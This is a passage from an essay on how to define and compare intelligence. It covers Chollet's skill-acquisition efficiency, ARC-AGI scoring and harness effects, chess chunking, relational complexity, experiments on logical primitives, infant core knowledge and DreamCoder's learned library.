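Real minds also use several resources at once, including time, memory, energy, money and other people's help. Adding these up requires a weight for each. Economists can use market prices, but Yudkowsky objected that this relies on hedge funds to value the resources, and that it can't be used to measure how smart a whole economy is, because the economy set the prices. We can't infer the right weights from a mind's own choices either. If it would give up one unit of memory only for two units of processing, memory may be twice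 as useful, or the mind may be half as good at using processing. Yudkowsky admitted that dividing by total resources was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

This is inclusion again, with each combination of task and budget treated as a separate problem. It is enough to compare natural selection with human engineers, which was the comparison Yudkowsky cared about most. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings, but he argued that engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would have produced far better designs. Often, though, the order depends on the budget. If X solves five problems in a minute and six in a day, while Y solves two in a minute and twenty in a day, then neither ranks above the other. A production function would show that X does better in a minute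 and Y does better in a day, but it wouldn't determine which of these advantages is intelligence.

Even a complete list of resources leaves out the work that went into a mind before the test. Yudkowsky noted that building Deep Blue was a single effort its programmers had already made, though the program still had to search for good moves in every game. If the programmers supplied most of the skill, it seems wrong to credit all of it to the machine.

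### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made this the basis of a definition in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task doesn't show intelligence by itself, because developers can produce any level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

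The definition's scope is the set of tasks on which we want to compare systems. Skill is how well a system does a task, and a task counts only if the system reaches some required level. Priors are whatever the system had before it began to learn, such as a chess program's opening book or an infant's tendency to see the world as made of objects. Experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far that experience falls short of determining what to do in the test. If the test only repeats the training examples, the difficulty is zero because the system can answer from memory.

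In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of w × G / (P + E),

where G is generalization difficulty, P is priors, E is experience, and w is how much the task counts. Suppose two people reach the same level at a card game after playing the same number of hands, and that G is 0.6, w is 1 and E is 0.2 for both. One had never played cards and has a P of 0.1, while the other knew a similar game and has a P of 0.4. The first scores 0.6/0.3 = 2, and the second 0.6/0.6 = 1. They now play equally well, but the first did more with less.

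Chollet's formula is a direct answer to Hanson, because it subtracts knowledge and still leaves something to measure. It also ignores speed, so two learners who need the same ten examples tie even if one takes longer. Chollet noted that one could also count computing time or energy, but his formula doesn't.

Nobody can calculate the full formula exactly, because it uses the lengths of shortest programs to measure priors, experience and difficulty. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem. Someone also still has to choose the tasks and their weights. Priors are especially hard to estimate. A language model is trained on trillions of words before its first test, and an adult human has a childhood and a long evolutionary history. P should include only the part of this background that helps with the task, and nobody knows how large that part is.

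The definition also separates intelligence from performance, which not everyone will accept. A machine built already knowing how to do everything would have very high priors and so a low score, even if it outdid every human at every task. It would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but not very intelligent by Chollet's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes a milder case, in which a system exceeds an educated adult on tasks that depend on knowledge but stays near the bottom on new kinds of reasoning. Someone worried about what a machine could do to us should care more about its performance, at least in the short run, but learning matters more for judging how it will cope with problems nobody has prepared it for.

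### What the ARC-AGI tests ask

Chollet's paper introduced a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, the rule may be to move the largest shape to the bottom and delete the others. The test-taker sees a new first grid and has to produce the second. The rules assume only basic notions that nearly all people share, such as objects and counting. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

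*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most AI approaches stayed below 20 per cent on the test until 2024, when the winners of a competition that limited computing power reached 55.5 per cent. The designers then made ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks combine several rules. The 2025 competition winners scored 24 per cent on it.

In both versions the test-taker receives all the examples at once, so the test can't show how much experience the test-taker needs. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. *Schema* (2026) describes each game as a 64-by-64 grid whose workings and objective the player has to discover by acting. Later levels are harder puzzles that combine what earlier levels introduced. The organisers have published 25 games and keep back two sets of 55 so that developers can't train on them. A player who gets stuck may restart a level, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World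 Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that the restart counts as an action.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a player spends some actions learning how a game works and others carrying out a plan, so the total on a first attempt reflects both. For each completed level, the organisers divide a human baseline, roughly the median for first-time players, by the player's number of actions and square the result. If the baseline is 20 actions, a player who needs 40 gets 25 per cent for the level, and one who needs 200 gets 1 per cent. A player who beats the baseline can get up to 115 per cent for a level, but the score for a whole game can't exceed 100 per cent.

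Because of the squaring, a program that finished every level but used fourteen times as many actions as people would score about 0.5 per cent. A tiny score therefore doesn't by itself show that a program couldn't finish the levels.

In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers hoped that this scoring would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between humans and AI. The scoring measures something close to Chollet's E, but it doesn't estimate P, and relies on new games to keep useful priors small. It also doesn't penalise thinking time, so a player may deliberate for an hour before each move without losing a point. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the further worry that the tests measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. For example, someone might be very good at working out unfamiliar grid games but slow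 to learn French.

### From half a per cent to almost everything

When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, by September, the model had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one called the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game, passes on its moves and manages what it can remember. The standard one lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders can't read, and compresses conversations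 that would otherwise be too long for the model.

ARC Prize adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels, partly by turning each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, written in a shorthand it made up. This is good evidence that a machine can learn a new game of this kind from less experience than most people need. However, the standard run cost about $26,000, which is roughly $470 a game if it covered the 55 semi-private games once.

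OpenAI had already found that the harness mattered. Enabling retained reasoning and compression tripled the ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With both settings on, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes further, reporting that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it got at maximum effort in the standard harness. Where both harnesses succeeded, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and were about 3.7 times faster. TNW also criticises news coverage, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with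 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because Sol's score came from the standard harness.

That criticism is fair, but the headline overstates it. Changing the model while keeping the same harness raises the score from 7.8 to 62.7, or about 55 points. Then changing the harness while keeping the new model raises it to 99.9, or about 37 more points. The harness can't explain the whole gain, since the same kind of settings only tripled Sol's scores.

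### Where a mind ends and its tools begin

Astra's score depends on whether its memory counts as part of Astra. In the standard harness, Astra is like a player who forgets every thought between moves except what is in a notebook. The people who set the baseline remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter, which preserves Astra's thoughts, is arguably closer to the conditions they played under. Preserving a player's own thoughts gives it no new information about the game, whereas if a harness contained a map of the games or a list of common rules, its designers would have done part of the player's learning.

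Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, would deny that either number belongs to Astra. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include its surroundings, other agents, language and technology. Their main example is a battery, a wire and a socket that together will light any bulb someone screws in. No one or two of these parts can light a bulb, so the disposition to do so belongs to the whole system. They conclude that intelligence is tied to particular contexts and tasks, and that we can't measure different agents' intelligence on a single scale.

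The example supports the first part of this conclusion better than the last. We can compare batteries by putting each of them in the same circuit, even though a battery lights nothing without one. If one battery gives a brighter light in every circuit we try, it ranks higher by inclusion. Likewise, neither Astra nor Sol could play without a harness, but Astra beats Sol in the standard one, and that is a comparison between the two models. The ranking would be in doubt only if another harness reversed the order.

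There is also some doubt about the first part. A glass breaks only when something hits it, yet we say that the glass is fragile, not the glass and the floor. Barack and Jaegle use fragility to explain what a disposition is, so their argument depends on a principled difference between a part of the system, like the wire, and an outside trigger, like the blow. The difference is clear enough for the light bulb, but with minds people disagree about it. For example, a notebook could be part of the player or something the player looks at.

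It may be better to choose the test conditions to suit the purpose of the comparison. To find out what a system could do once released, testers should give it every tool it is likely to have. To find out whether a new model learns better than the old one, they should give both the same harness. To compare a machine with people, they should give the people equivalent help, so if the machine may keep written notes, the people should have pencil and paper.

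Counting only what happens inside the head wouldn't give a more stable answer, because with practice people can learn to imagine a tool instead of using it. Experienced abacus users can calculate by moving imagined beads. A rule that excludes tools would credit them with this skill only once they stopped needing the wooden abacus, even though they had been using the skill for years.

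## What a cognitive primitive is

A cognitive primitive is a mental operation or representation that a mind uses as a single step, without assembling it from parts at the time. For example, a beginner has to count the beads in an imagined row, but someone who has used an abacus for years can read the number at a glance, because practice has turned several mental steps into one. Two minds that run at the same speed could differ in their primitives, so primitives might be part of the extra quality that Hanson doubted.

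In 1996 Yudkowsky used the term "semantic primitives" for primitives that carry meaning, and gave as examples visual images, motor skills, causal links and "God knows what".

### Obvious, comprehensible and inventable

Yudkowsky defined smartness as what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can comprehend and what it can invent. What is obvious in retrospect depends on which semantic primitives the mind has, and what is obvious depends on how it manipulates them. What it can comprehend depends on how its primitives fit together into larger structures, and what it can invent depends on how it manipulates those structures. The definition is easier to follow as a table:

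| | In a single step | By putting steps together |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | Obvious | Can invent |
| After someone shows it | Obvious in retrospect | Can comprehend |

Sums of odd numbers can illustrate all four. It is obvious to most adults that a two-by-two square of dots contains four dots. Adding up the odd numbers from 1 gives 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, then 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, and the total is always a square number. Few people see why without help, but a drawing makes it obvious in retrospect. Three dots fit around a single dot in an L shape to make a two-by-two square, five more fit around that to make a three-by-three square, and so on.

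More strangely, 1³ + 2³ + 3³ is 36, which is the square of 1 + 2 + 3, and the same pattern holds however many cubes we add. This is because each cube is the sum of the next few odd numbers: 1³ is 1, 2³ is 3 + 5, and 3³ is 7 + 9 + 11. The first three cubes together are therefore the sum of the first six odd numbers, which is 6². Most people can't see all this at once but can comprehend it by following the steps, while anyone who finds the argument without help has invented it.

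The same fact can belong in different cells for different people. A mathematician may find the argument about cubes obvious, while a child who can't yet multiply won't follow it. But someone who heard the argument at school last week may find it obvious too, so by this definition every lesson makes a person a little smarter. The definition doesn't separate intelligence from knowledge, which Chollet's later formula tries to do.

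### The comparison with P and NP

Yudkowsky meant his comparison with P and NP to cover both columns of the table, but it works best for inventing and comprehending. Suppose an argument has six steps, and a mind has ten primitives to choose from at each step. Following the argument takes six steps, but finding it by trial could mean going through nearly all of the million possible sequences. Each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by ten.

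The comparison with complexity theory works less well for what is obvious and what is obvious in retrospect. Both take a single step, so the theory has no growth in length to describe, and success depends on whether the right idea comes to mind.

Comprehending is also more than checking. Anyone can check that 1 + 8 + 27 and 6² both equal 36 without seeing why they are equal. Even if P equals NP, inventing might still be hopelessly slower than comprehending, because P allows methods whose running time grows with the hundredth power of a problem's size.

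### The Perceptual Transcend

Yudkowsky used his definition to describe a superior mind. What he called a "Perceptual Transcend" happens when everything a mind could comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect and everything it could invent becomes obvious. In the table, the contents of the right-hand column move into the left-hand one. One generation's structures become the next generation's primitives, so the new mind could take in all of human knowledge "in a single flash of experience", as we take in a picture.

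He thought this would be fairly easy to engineer with enough computing power, since a computer could automate any structure until it worked as a primitive. He left open whether the new mind could invent new kinds of structure, but argued that it could at least build the old kinds out of its new primitives. He doubted that a second Transcend would follow, because there are probably better ways to improve a mind. He admitted that he had invented the idea in "maybe thirty seconds".

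Computing power alone may not be enough. A mind with ten primitives can form a million six-step structures. If it stored each of these as a new primitive, it could form 10^36 six-step structures from them, far too many for any computer to store.

A larger set of primitives also gives a mind more to search through. Suppose one new primitive shortens the six-step argument to two steps. With eleven primitives, the mind has only 121 two-step sequences to search, instead of the million six-step sequences it had with ten. But if it acquires a thousand new primitives, it has 1,010², or about 1.02 million, two-step sequences to search, slightly more than the original million. So the mind has to acquire useful primitives and think of the right one at the right time.

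The definition works without the Transcend. We could list what each of two schoolchildren finds obvious, finds obvious in retrospect, can comprehend and can invent, and then compare the lists by inclusion. This would leave some pairs unranked, such as a composer and a critic who understands more music but can't write any. The description of the superior mind depends on the definition, but the definition doesn't depend on it. (Whether we could understand a mind after a Transcend is a separate question.)

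The definition gives an observer no way to tell whether someone took in an idea in one step or assembled it quickly from several, so Forste's complaint about measurement still applies. Psychologists had already worked on this problem for decades.

### Elementary processes and components

In their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, described a person as a system that runs programs built from a list of elementary information processes, such as reading a symbol, comparing two symbols or storing one. They asked people to think aloud while solving puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit, and then tried to write programs that took the same steps.

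These processes are small and general, and unlike Yudkowsky's primitives, they have no meaning of their own. Two people could have the same elementary processes and still find very different things obvious, just as two identical computers can run different programs. Newell and Simon called a process elementary because their theory didn't break it down further, though the brain may need many smaller steps to carry it out.

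In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Sternberg looked for larger steps, which he called components. To complete "lawyer is to client as doctor is to ...", a person has to take in the terms, infer how a lawyer is related to a client, see that the doctor corresponds to the lawyer, and apply the relation to get "patient". Sternberg estimated how long each component takes by showing people part of the problem before he started the clock. Someone who has already taken in the first two terms finishes sooner, by roughly the time that part takes.

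He found that better reasoners tended to spend more time taking in the terms and less on the later steps. So even if we could measure every component precisely, the better reasoner wouldn't be faster at every one.

### Chunks on a chessboard

Neither list explains how several steps become one. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) describes how people get around a limited memory by recoding items into larger units, called chunks. Few people can remember the eighteen digits 101000100111001110 after hearing them once. But someone who has learned to read each group of three as a single digit, so that 101 is 5 and 000 is 0, only has to remember 504716.

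Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, looked for chunks in the memories of three chess players: a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and tried to rebuild it from memory. Some positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. With these positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on his first attempt, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4.

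The researchers then scattered the pieces over the board at random. The master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master evidently didn't have a better memory in general. He also hadn't simply memorised whole games. In a further test with nine positions, he placed 83 per cent of the pieces correctly in the four he recognised and 79 per cent in the five he didn't.

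Chase and Simon used timing to find the chunks. In another task, players copied a position they could look at freely, and they rarely paused for more than two seconds between pieces placed after a single glance. So Chase and Simon treated any longer pause in the memory task as a boundary between chunks. Pieces within a chunk were usually close together, of the same colour or defending each other, while pieces on either side of a long pause had such relations only about as often as chance would predict. The pauses are therefore some evidence of what a player treats as a single unit, which Yudkowsky's definition lacked.

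The master's first chunk from a middle-game position contained 3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. Most of his chunks were familiar arrangements, such as a chain of pawns or a king behind its usual defences. He also recalled more chunks than the beginner, 7.7 compared with 5.3, although Chase and Simon had expected the number to be the same for everyone. They suggested that he might have grouped his chunks into larger units or worked out where some of the pieces ought to be, but they couldn't tell from only one player at each level.

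Experts keep a small advantage even when the material is random. For years, textbooks said they lose it completely, a claim Simon himself later helped to correct. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected thirteen comparisons and found that the strongest players recalled more than the weakest in all but one, the 1973 experiment. A player rated 400 points higher than another, who should score about ten times as many points in games between the two, remembers roughly one more piece on a random board and five more on a real one.

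This correction supports chunking. A random board will contain a few familiar patterns by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will notice more of them. If masters relied only on understanding the position as a whole, they should have no advantage on random boards, which offer nothing to understand. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found the same effect beyond chess, including among musicians and programmers. Experts recalled random material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that researchers may not have published.

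Other parts of the original theory fit the evidence less well. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* notes that masters can recall several boards shown one after another, and that distracting them affects their recall relatively little. Both findings would be hard to explain if masters kept their chunks only in a small short-term memory.

Chunking is the human version of Yudkowsky's Transcend, since a master sees as single units the structures that a beginner has to assemble. It also supports what Yudkowsky wrote about the obvious. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had earlier found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, but think of good moves first.

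But human chunking is slow and narrow. Simon and Chase estimated that becoming an expert takes about ten years of intense practice, and Gobet and Simon describe a 1927 study in which leading masters did better than other people only on tests involving chess material. Chunking is therefore good evidence for Hanson's view, because much of what looks like a special quality in a chess master is knowledge that he can use in a single step.

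### How many things a person can relate at once

Larger chunks don't remove the limit on how many chunks a person can handle at once. According to *The Magical Mystery Four*, young adults have a central memory store that holds only three to five meaningful items. Understanding a structure requires both storing its parts and seeing how they are related.

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed measuring a task's complexity by the number of things a person must consider together to do it. "Larger than" relates two things, and "2 is to 3 as 4 is to 6" relates four. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* reports that most two-year-olds can handle two related things, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four.

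Testing the limit in adults is difficult because people break a complicated problem into easier parts. Graeme Halford and three colleagues tried to prevent this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) by asking people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. An interaction occurs when the effect of one variable depends on another. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* describes a later version of the task, which is about buying cakes. If people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for chocolate cakes than for carrot cakes, that is a two-way interaction. If this difference between chocolate and carrot is larger when the cakes have icing, it is a three-way interaction. Leaving out any of the variables gives the wrong answer, so participants have to consider them all together.

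*You can handle four variables at a time* (2005) quotes a description of the participants as academics used to interpreting this kind of data. Even so, they were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they did no better than chance with five-way interactions. The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, reported that their confidence also fell. It warned that overloaded workers may resort to a simplified version of a task and make the wrong decision.

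This suggests that people can relate about four variables at once, but it doesn't show that relating them is the only difficulty. *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* points out that a task also becomes harder when people have to keep other information in mind for later, even if they don't have to relate it to anything.

People can also get around the limit by chunking. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of velocity, which is distance divided by time and so relates three variables. A speedometer turns these into a single number, leaving room to think about other things. But while someone is thinking only of that number, they can't use the relation behind it to work out how the velocity would change if the same journey took longer.

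A limit like this gives us one way to describe a more capable mind without imagining its thoughts. If people can relate four variables at once and another mind can relate six, that mind should be able to interpret five-way interactions that people can't without splitting them up. People could set the questions and use a computer to check the answers. Correct answers would show that the mind can relate more variables than people can, but not that it is better at everything else.

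### Finer steps and hidden levels

Yudkowsky described the Transcend in terms of larger primitives, but he soon became interested in finer ones. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) guessed that giving more neurons to a mental ability would produce "a finer perceptual granularity", meaning the mind could split a concept into its parts almost instantly and then think about them. He imagined six billion people who know a trillion words, and an AI that has heard only a hundred but has worked out the concept of a letter. With letters, the AI can write down words it has never heard. A mind benefits from both larger and finer primitives. In the speedometer example, a single number is quicker to use, but the mind needs the parts when something changes.

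By 2002, Yudkowsky had largely replaced the idea of primitives with a description of several levels. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divided the mind into code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation, which we notice as talking to ourselves about a problem. It argued that a concept only looks like a simple unit. When Yudkowsky tried to picture a triangular light bulb, he saw a pyramid with rounded edges in less than a second. But something in his mind had to pick out a triangle's shape rather than its colour, turn a flat figure into a solid one, and round off the edges because sharp glass is dangerous. He offered this as an illustration, not as evidence, because people are poor observers of their own thinking.

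He thought AI researchers had often made the mistake of treating concepts as units with no internal structure. As an analogy, he used a computer chip that adds two 32-digit binary numbers. To a programmer, addition is one step. Someone who didn't know that the chip works digit by digit might try to reproduce it by listing every sum, which would take about eighteen billion billion entries. A Perceptual Transcend that simply stores every structure has the same problem. A mind can avoid it by producing each result when needed, as the chip does.

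On his website, Yudkowsky later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier, including the 1996 definition, "completely obsolete". He no longer considered the 2002 theory useful for building an AI from scratch, but still thought it was a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. This is a reason not to treat the definition as his current view, but it isn't an argument against the definition, and the evidence on chunking doesn't depend on his opinion.

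### Innate, learned and chosen primitives

A primitive can be innate, like the ability to see colours. The 2002 paper gives a reason to expect people to share their more complex innate abilities. If an eye needed five parts, each depending on its own gene, and only a fifth of people had each gene, only one person in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye. Evolution can build something that complicated only if nearly everyone already has most of the parts. Studies of why some people do better on tests than others would therefore tell us little about complex innate primitives, and so would g. Comparing species should help more, as should studying the "core knowledge" that some psychologists attribute to infants.

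Learned primitives, such as a chess player's chunks, vary much more from person to person. They are also easier to study, because researchers can test someone before and after practice. If a beginner places four pawns one at a time, with long pauses, and a year later places all four within two seconds, the pawns have probably become one chunk.

Sometimes, though, a primitive comes only from the language someone chose to describe the mind. In logic, we can take "and" and "not" as basic, or we can take only "nand", where "A nand B" is true unless A and B are both true. Then "not A" becomes "A nand A", and "A and B" becomes "not (A nand B)". Both languages describe the same reasoning correctly, but "and" is a single step in one and several in the other. The choice of reference machine caused a similar problem for Legg and Hutter's measure.

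The choice of language can therefore determine which of two minds seems to have the richer primitives. Pauses and mistakes are better evidence because they don't depend on the description. A master pauses between groups of pieces, whatever a psychologist calls them.

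## Testing a proposed set of primitives

Descriptions of reasoning that use only "nand" can express everything that those using "and", "or" and "not" can, and any two universal programming languages can compute the same functions. So a full list of the problems a mind could solve given enough time doesn't reveal its primitives.

The descriptions do differ in length. "A xor B", short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of A and B is true. With "and", "or" and "not", the shortest way to write it is (A or B) and not (A and B), which uses four connectives. With "nand" alone it is (A nand (A nand B)) nand (B nand (A nand B)), which uses five. This table counts the connectives in four simple rules:

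| Rule | Using and, or, not | Using only nand | Using and, or, not, xor |
|---|---|---|---|
| not A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A or B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A xor B | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose people find a rule harder to learn when it is longer in whatever language their minds use. If that language has "and", "or" and "not", they should find xor much harder than "or". If it has only "nand", they should find xor only somewhat harder than "or", but "A and B" harder than "not A". If xor is itself a primitive, they should learn xor and "or" equally fast.

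Mistakes, transfer and the order in which people learn concepts can also help to decide between lists of primitives. Someone who builds xor out of "or" may learn "A or B" first, and then make mistakes only when both A and B are true. If practice turns xor into a single unit, someone who has learned it with colours should learn it faster with sizes.

### Learning what "wudsy" means

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, used this idea to compare whole lists of primitives. They asked 1,596 people recruited online to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. Each person saw 25 sets of one to five shapes, which varied in form, colour and size, and said which shapes in each set were wudsy. The correct answers then appeared and stayed on the screen. The word had 108 possible meanings, from "circle" to "the same shape as exactly one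 other blue object", and each person learned an average of about four.

For each list of primitives, the researchers built a simulated learner that initially gives shorter rules higher probability and updates those probabilities after every set. The learner has an imperfect memory, and each of its operations has an adjustable probability, so "or" can be less probable than "and". These probabilities have to be adjustable because people learned "circle and blue" more easily than "circle or blue", as they had in many earlier experiments. But adjustable numbers can make a bad theory fit the data, so the researchers set them using one sequence of shapes for each meaning and tested the predictions on another.

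These are some of the results for the meanings that need only simple logic. The score reflects the probability each learner assigned to people's actual answers, and the last column gives the share of the variation in those answers that the learner explained.

| Learner | Points behind the best score | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| And, or, not, implies, if and only if | 0 | 88% |
| And, or, not, if and only if | 8 | 88% |
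| And, or, not, always arranged as an "or" of "ands" | 47 | 89% |
| And, or, not, in any arrangement | 130 | 87% |
| Nand only | 519 | 84% |
| Remembered examples, with no rules | 7,338 | 55% |

The "nand" learner did significantly worse than the best one, so people probably don't build these rules out of "nand". Yet it still explained 84 per cent of the variation. Someone who had tested only "nand" might have concluded that people do build the rules from it, so a good fit is little evidence for a set of primitives until someone has tested a rival set.

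The evidence for a longer list than "and", "or" and "not" is weaker. "A if and only if B" is true when A and B are both true or both false, so xor is its opposite, and a learner with this connective can write xor in two steps instead of four. Adding it helped most with the xor meanings. But the main statistical test found no significant difference between the best learner and the one with only "and", "or" and "not". A learner that always arranged those three in the same way also did nearly as well as the best. So we can't tell from the data whether people have an extra primitive or just a habit of arranging those three. Xor doesn't seem to be a single step, though, since people learned "circle or blue" more easily than "circle xor blue".

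Over all 108 meanings, the best learner also had "there exists", "for all" and "at most one". It explained 66 per cent of the variation, compared with 58 per cent for the five connectives alone. People learned "there is another object of the same colour" quite quickly, although the connectives can't express it. Operations that range over properties, as in "there is some colour that every object has", made the predictions worse in every combination the researchers tried.

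Piantadosi and colleagues point out that they tested what is natural to learn, not what people are able to think. People can understand "nand", for example. They also gave every learner the same ready-made features (shape, colour and size), so the experiment couldn't test whether those are primitive. Their participants were adults, who may have picked up "and" and "or" from years of talking. A small piece of evidence suggests that participants weren't simply thinking in English. Those learning "the unique tallest" and those learning "one of the tallest" both described their rule as "tallest", which doesn't distinguish the two.

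A similar method works outside logic. Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues studied how people expect a curve to continue (*Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions*, 2016). They found that people prefer continuations built from simpler parts, such as a repeating wave added to a steady rise. This is evidence that people combine parts, but weaker evidence about which parts are basic.

### What infants start with

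Researchers have to study infants to find primitives that people haven't picked up from language. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) argues that infants have six systems of "core knowledge", which deal with objects, places, number, geometric form, agents and social beings. These systems work automatically and unconsciously from early infancy, last into adulthood and, where researchers have looked, exist in other animals.

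A core system can be complicated inside. Spelke compares the object system to the physics engine of a video game, which calculates where every object will be a moment later. The calculation takes many steps, but the infant gets the result without having to assemble it, so the system still counts as a primitive by the definition used here.

One of the main experiments, by Philip Kellman and Spelke, tested whether four-month-olds see a partly hidden object as whole. The infants watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Infants look at a display less as it becomes familiar, so the researchers waited until their interest had dropped, then removed the block to show, on alternate trials, either one unbroken rod or two short rods with a gap between them. An infant who had taken the rod to be whole should find the two pieces more surprising and look at them longer. The infants looked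 equally long at both displays when the rod had been still, but they looked longer at the two pieces when its visible ends had moved back and forth together, as if they had taken the rod to be whole.

To test whether the infants were only responding to movement across the eye, the researchers put them in a moving chair. When an infant moved past a still rod, the rod's image slid across the eye, but when the rod moved along with the infant, the image stayed in place. The infants took the rod to be whole only when the rod itself moved, whether or not its image moved across the eye.

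Infants' mistakes are just as informative. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck that came out from one side of a screen and went back, and then a shoe that did the same on the other side. When the screen was removed to reveal only one object, the infants weren't surprised, even though they had noticed that the two looked different. But when there were two screens with a visible gap between them, infants did expect two objects. The object system apparently tracks things by how they move and ignores what they look like. An adult who listed primitives without running experiments would be unlikely to include that limitation.

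Rats and toddlers share another limitation. Disoriented rats in a rectangular room look for hidden food by the distances and directions of the walls, and ignore that one wall is white and the others are black. Toddlers of eighteen months also ignore coloured walls. Adults do use the colours, but in a room without any, they search only the corners that fit the room's shape, even though many say they guessed. The number system also has a characteristic limit. Newborns can match sounds to the right number of objects when the choice is between four and twelve, but not when it is between four and eight.

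Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, agree that some concepts are innate but find six systems "too confining". They think infants also need, among other things, an innate way to represent what is merely possible. Spelke replies that this ability may well be innate but builds on the system for places. When a rat finds its usual path blocked, it pauses while the cells that represent places fire in sequences that match different routes to its goal, then sets off along one of them. She concedes that this kind of planning takes more systems than her book discussed. The individual experimental findings are therefore better supported than the claim that there are six systems.

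Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that calling core knowledge a product of evolution doesn't explain how it develops in each infant. Spelke replies mostly by disputing their definition of "learning" as any functional change that results from experience, which she thinks is too broad because it would include concussion. Her point about the definition is fair, but it doesn't explain how core knowledge develops. Elsewhere she guesses that brain activity before birth might prepare a baby's brain for solid objects. Before mice have seen anything, their visual systems produce similar activity, with patterns like those that moving through a scene will later cause. Another critic, Vincent Reid, suggests that babies may learn from light that reaches the womb. Spelke replies that this kind of learning can't explain much, because rats raised in the dark see at least as well at first as newborn humans.

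*Core morality?* (2023) disputes Spelke's division between a system for agents and a system for social beings. Spelke holds that the two systems don't communicate until infants are about ten months old, so younger infants can't understand social goals, but *Core morality?* reviews evidence that younger infants do understand them. For example, after watching a puppet try and fail to climb a hill, infants as young as three months tend to look at a character who helped it rather than one who didn't. Spelke suggests that the helper may just be more interesting because its action ended the failures. The looking times fit both explanations, so they can't settle whether infants have one system here or two. Spelke proposes looking for signs in behaviour or brain activity that accompany social engagement but not curiosity.

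### A program that adds to its own primitives

Researchers have to infer an infant's primitives, but they can read DreamCoder's because the program keeps them in a written library, which it adds to as it learns. In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) gave the program each task as a set of example inputs and outputs. To learn to sort, it saw a few jumbled lists of numbers, each with its sorted version. The program then repeated three stages.

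In the first stage, called waking, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve the tasks, starting with the most probable. It assigns higher probabilities to shorter programs.

In the abstraction stage, DreamCoder looks for pieces that its successful programs share and turns some of them into new library functions. It adds a function only if this reduces the total length of the library and the programs. For example, if three programs contain the same eight-symbol piece, writing it out each time takes 24 symbols, but storing it once and calling it by a one-symbol name takes 8 + 3 = 11. If only one program used the piece, storing and calling it would take 9 symbols instead of 8. Before this search, DreamCoder rewrites the programs in equivalent ways, because two of them may do the same thing without looking alike.

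In the dreaming stage, DreamCoder trains a neural network to predict which functions a task will need. DreamCoder trains it on tasks it has already solved and on new tasks created by running random programs from the library.

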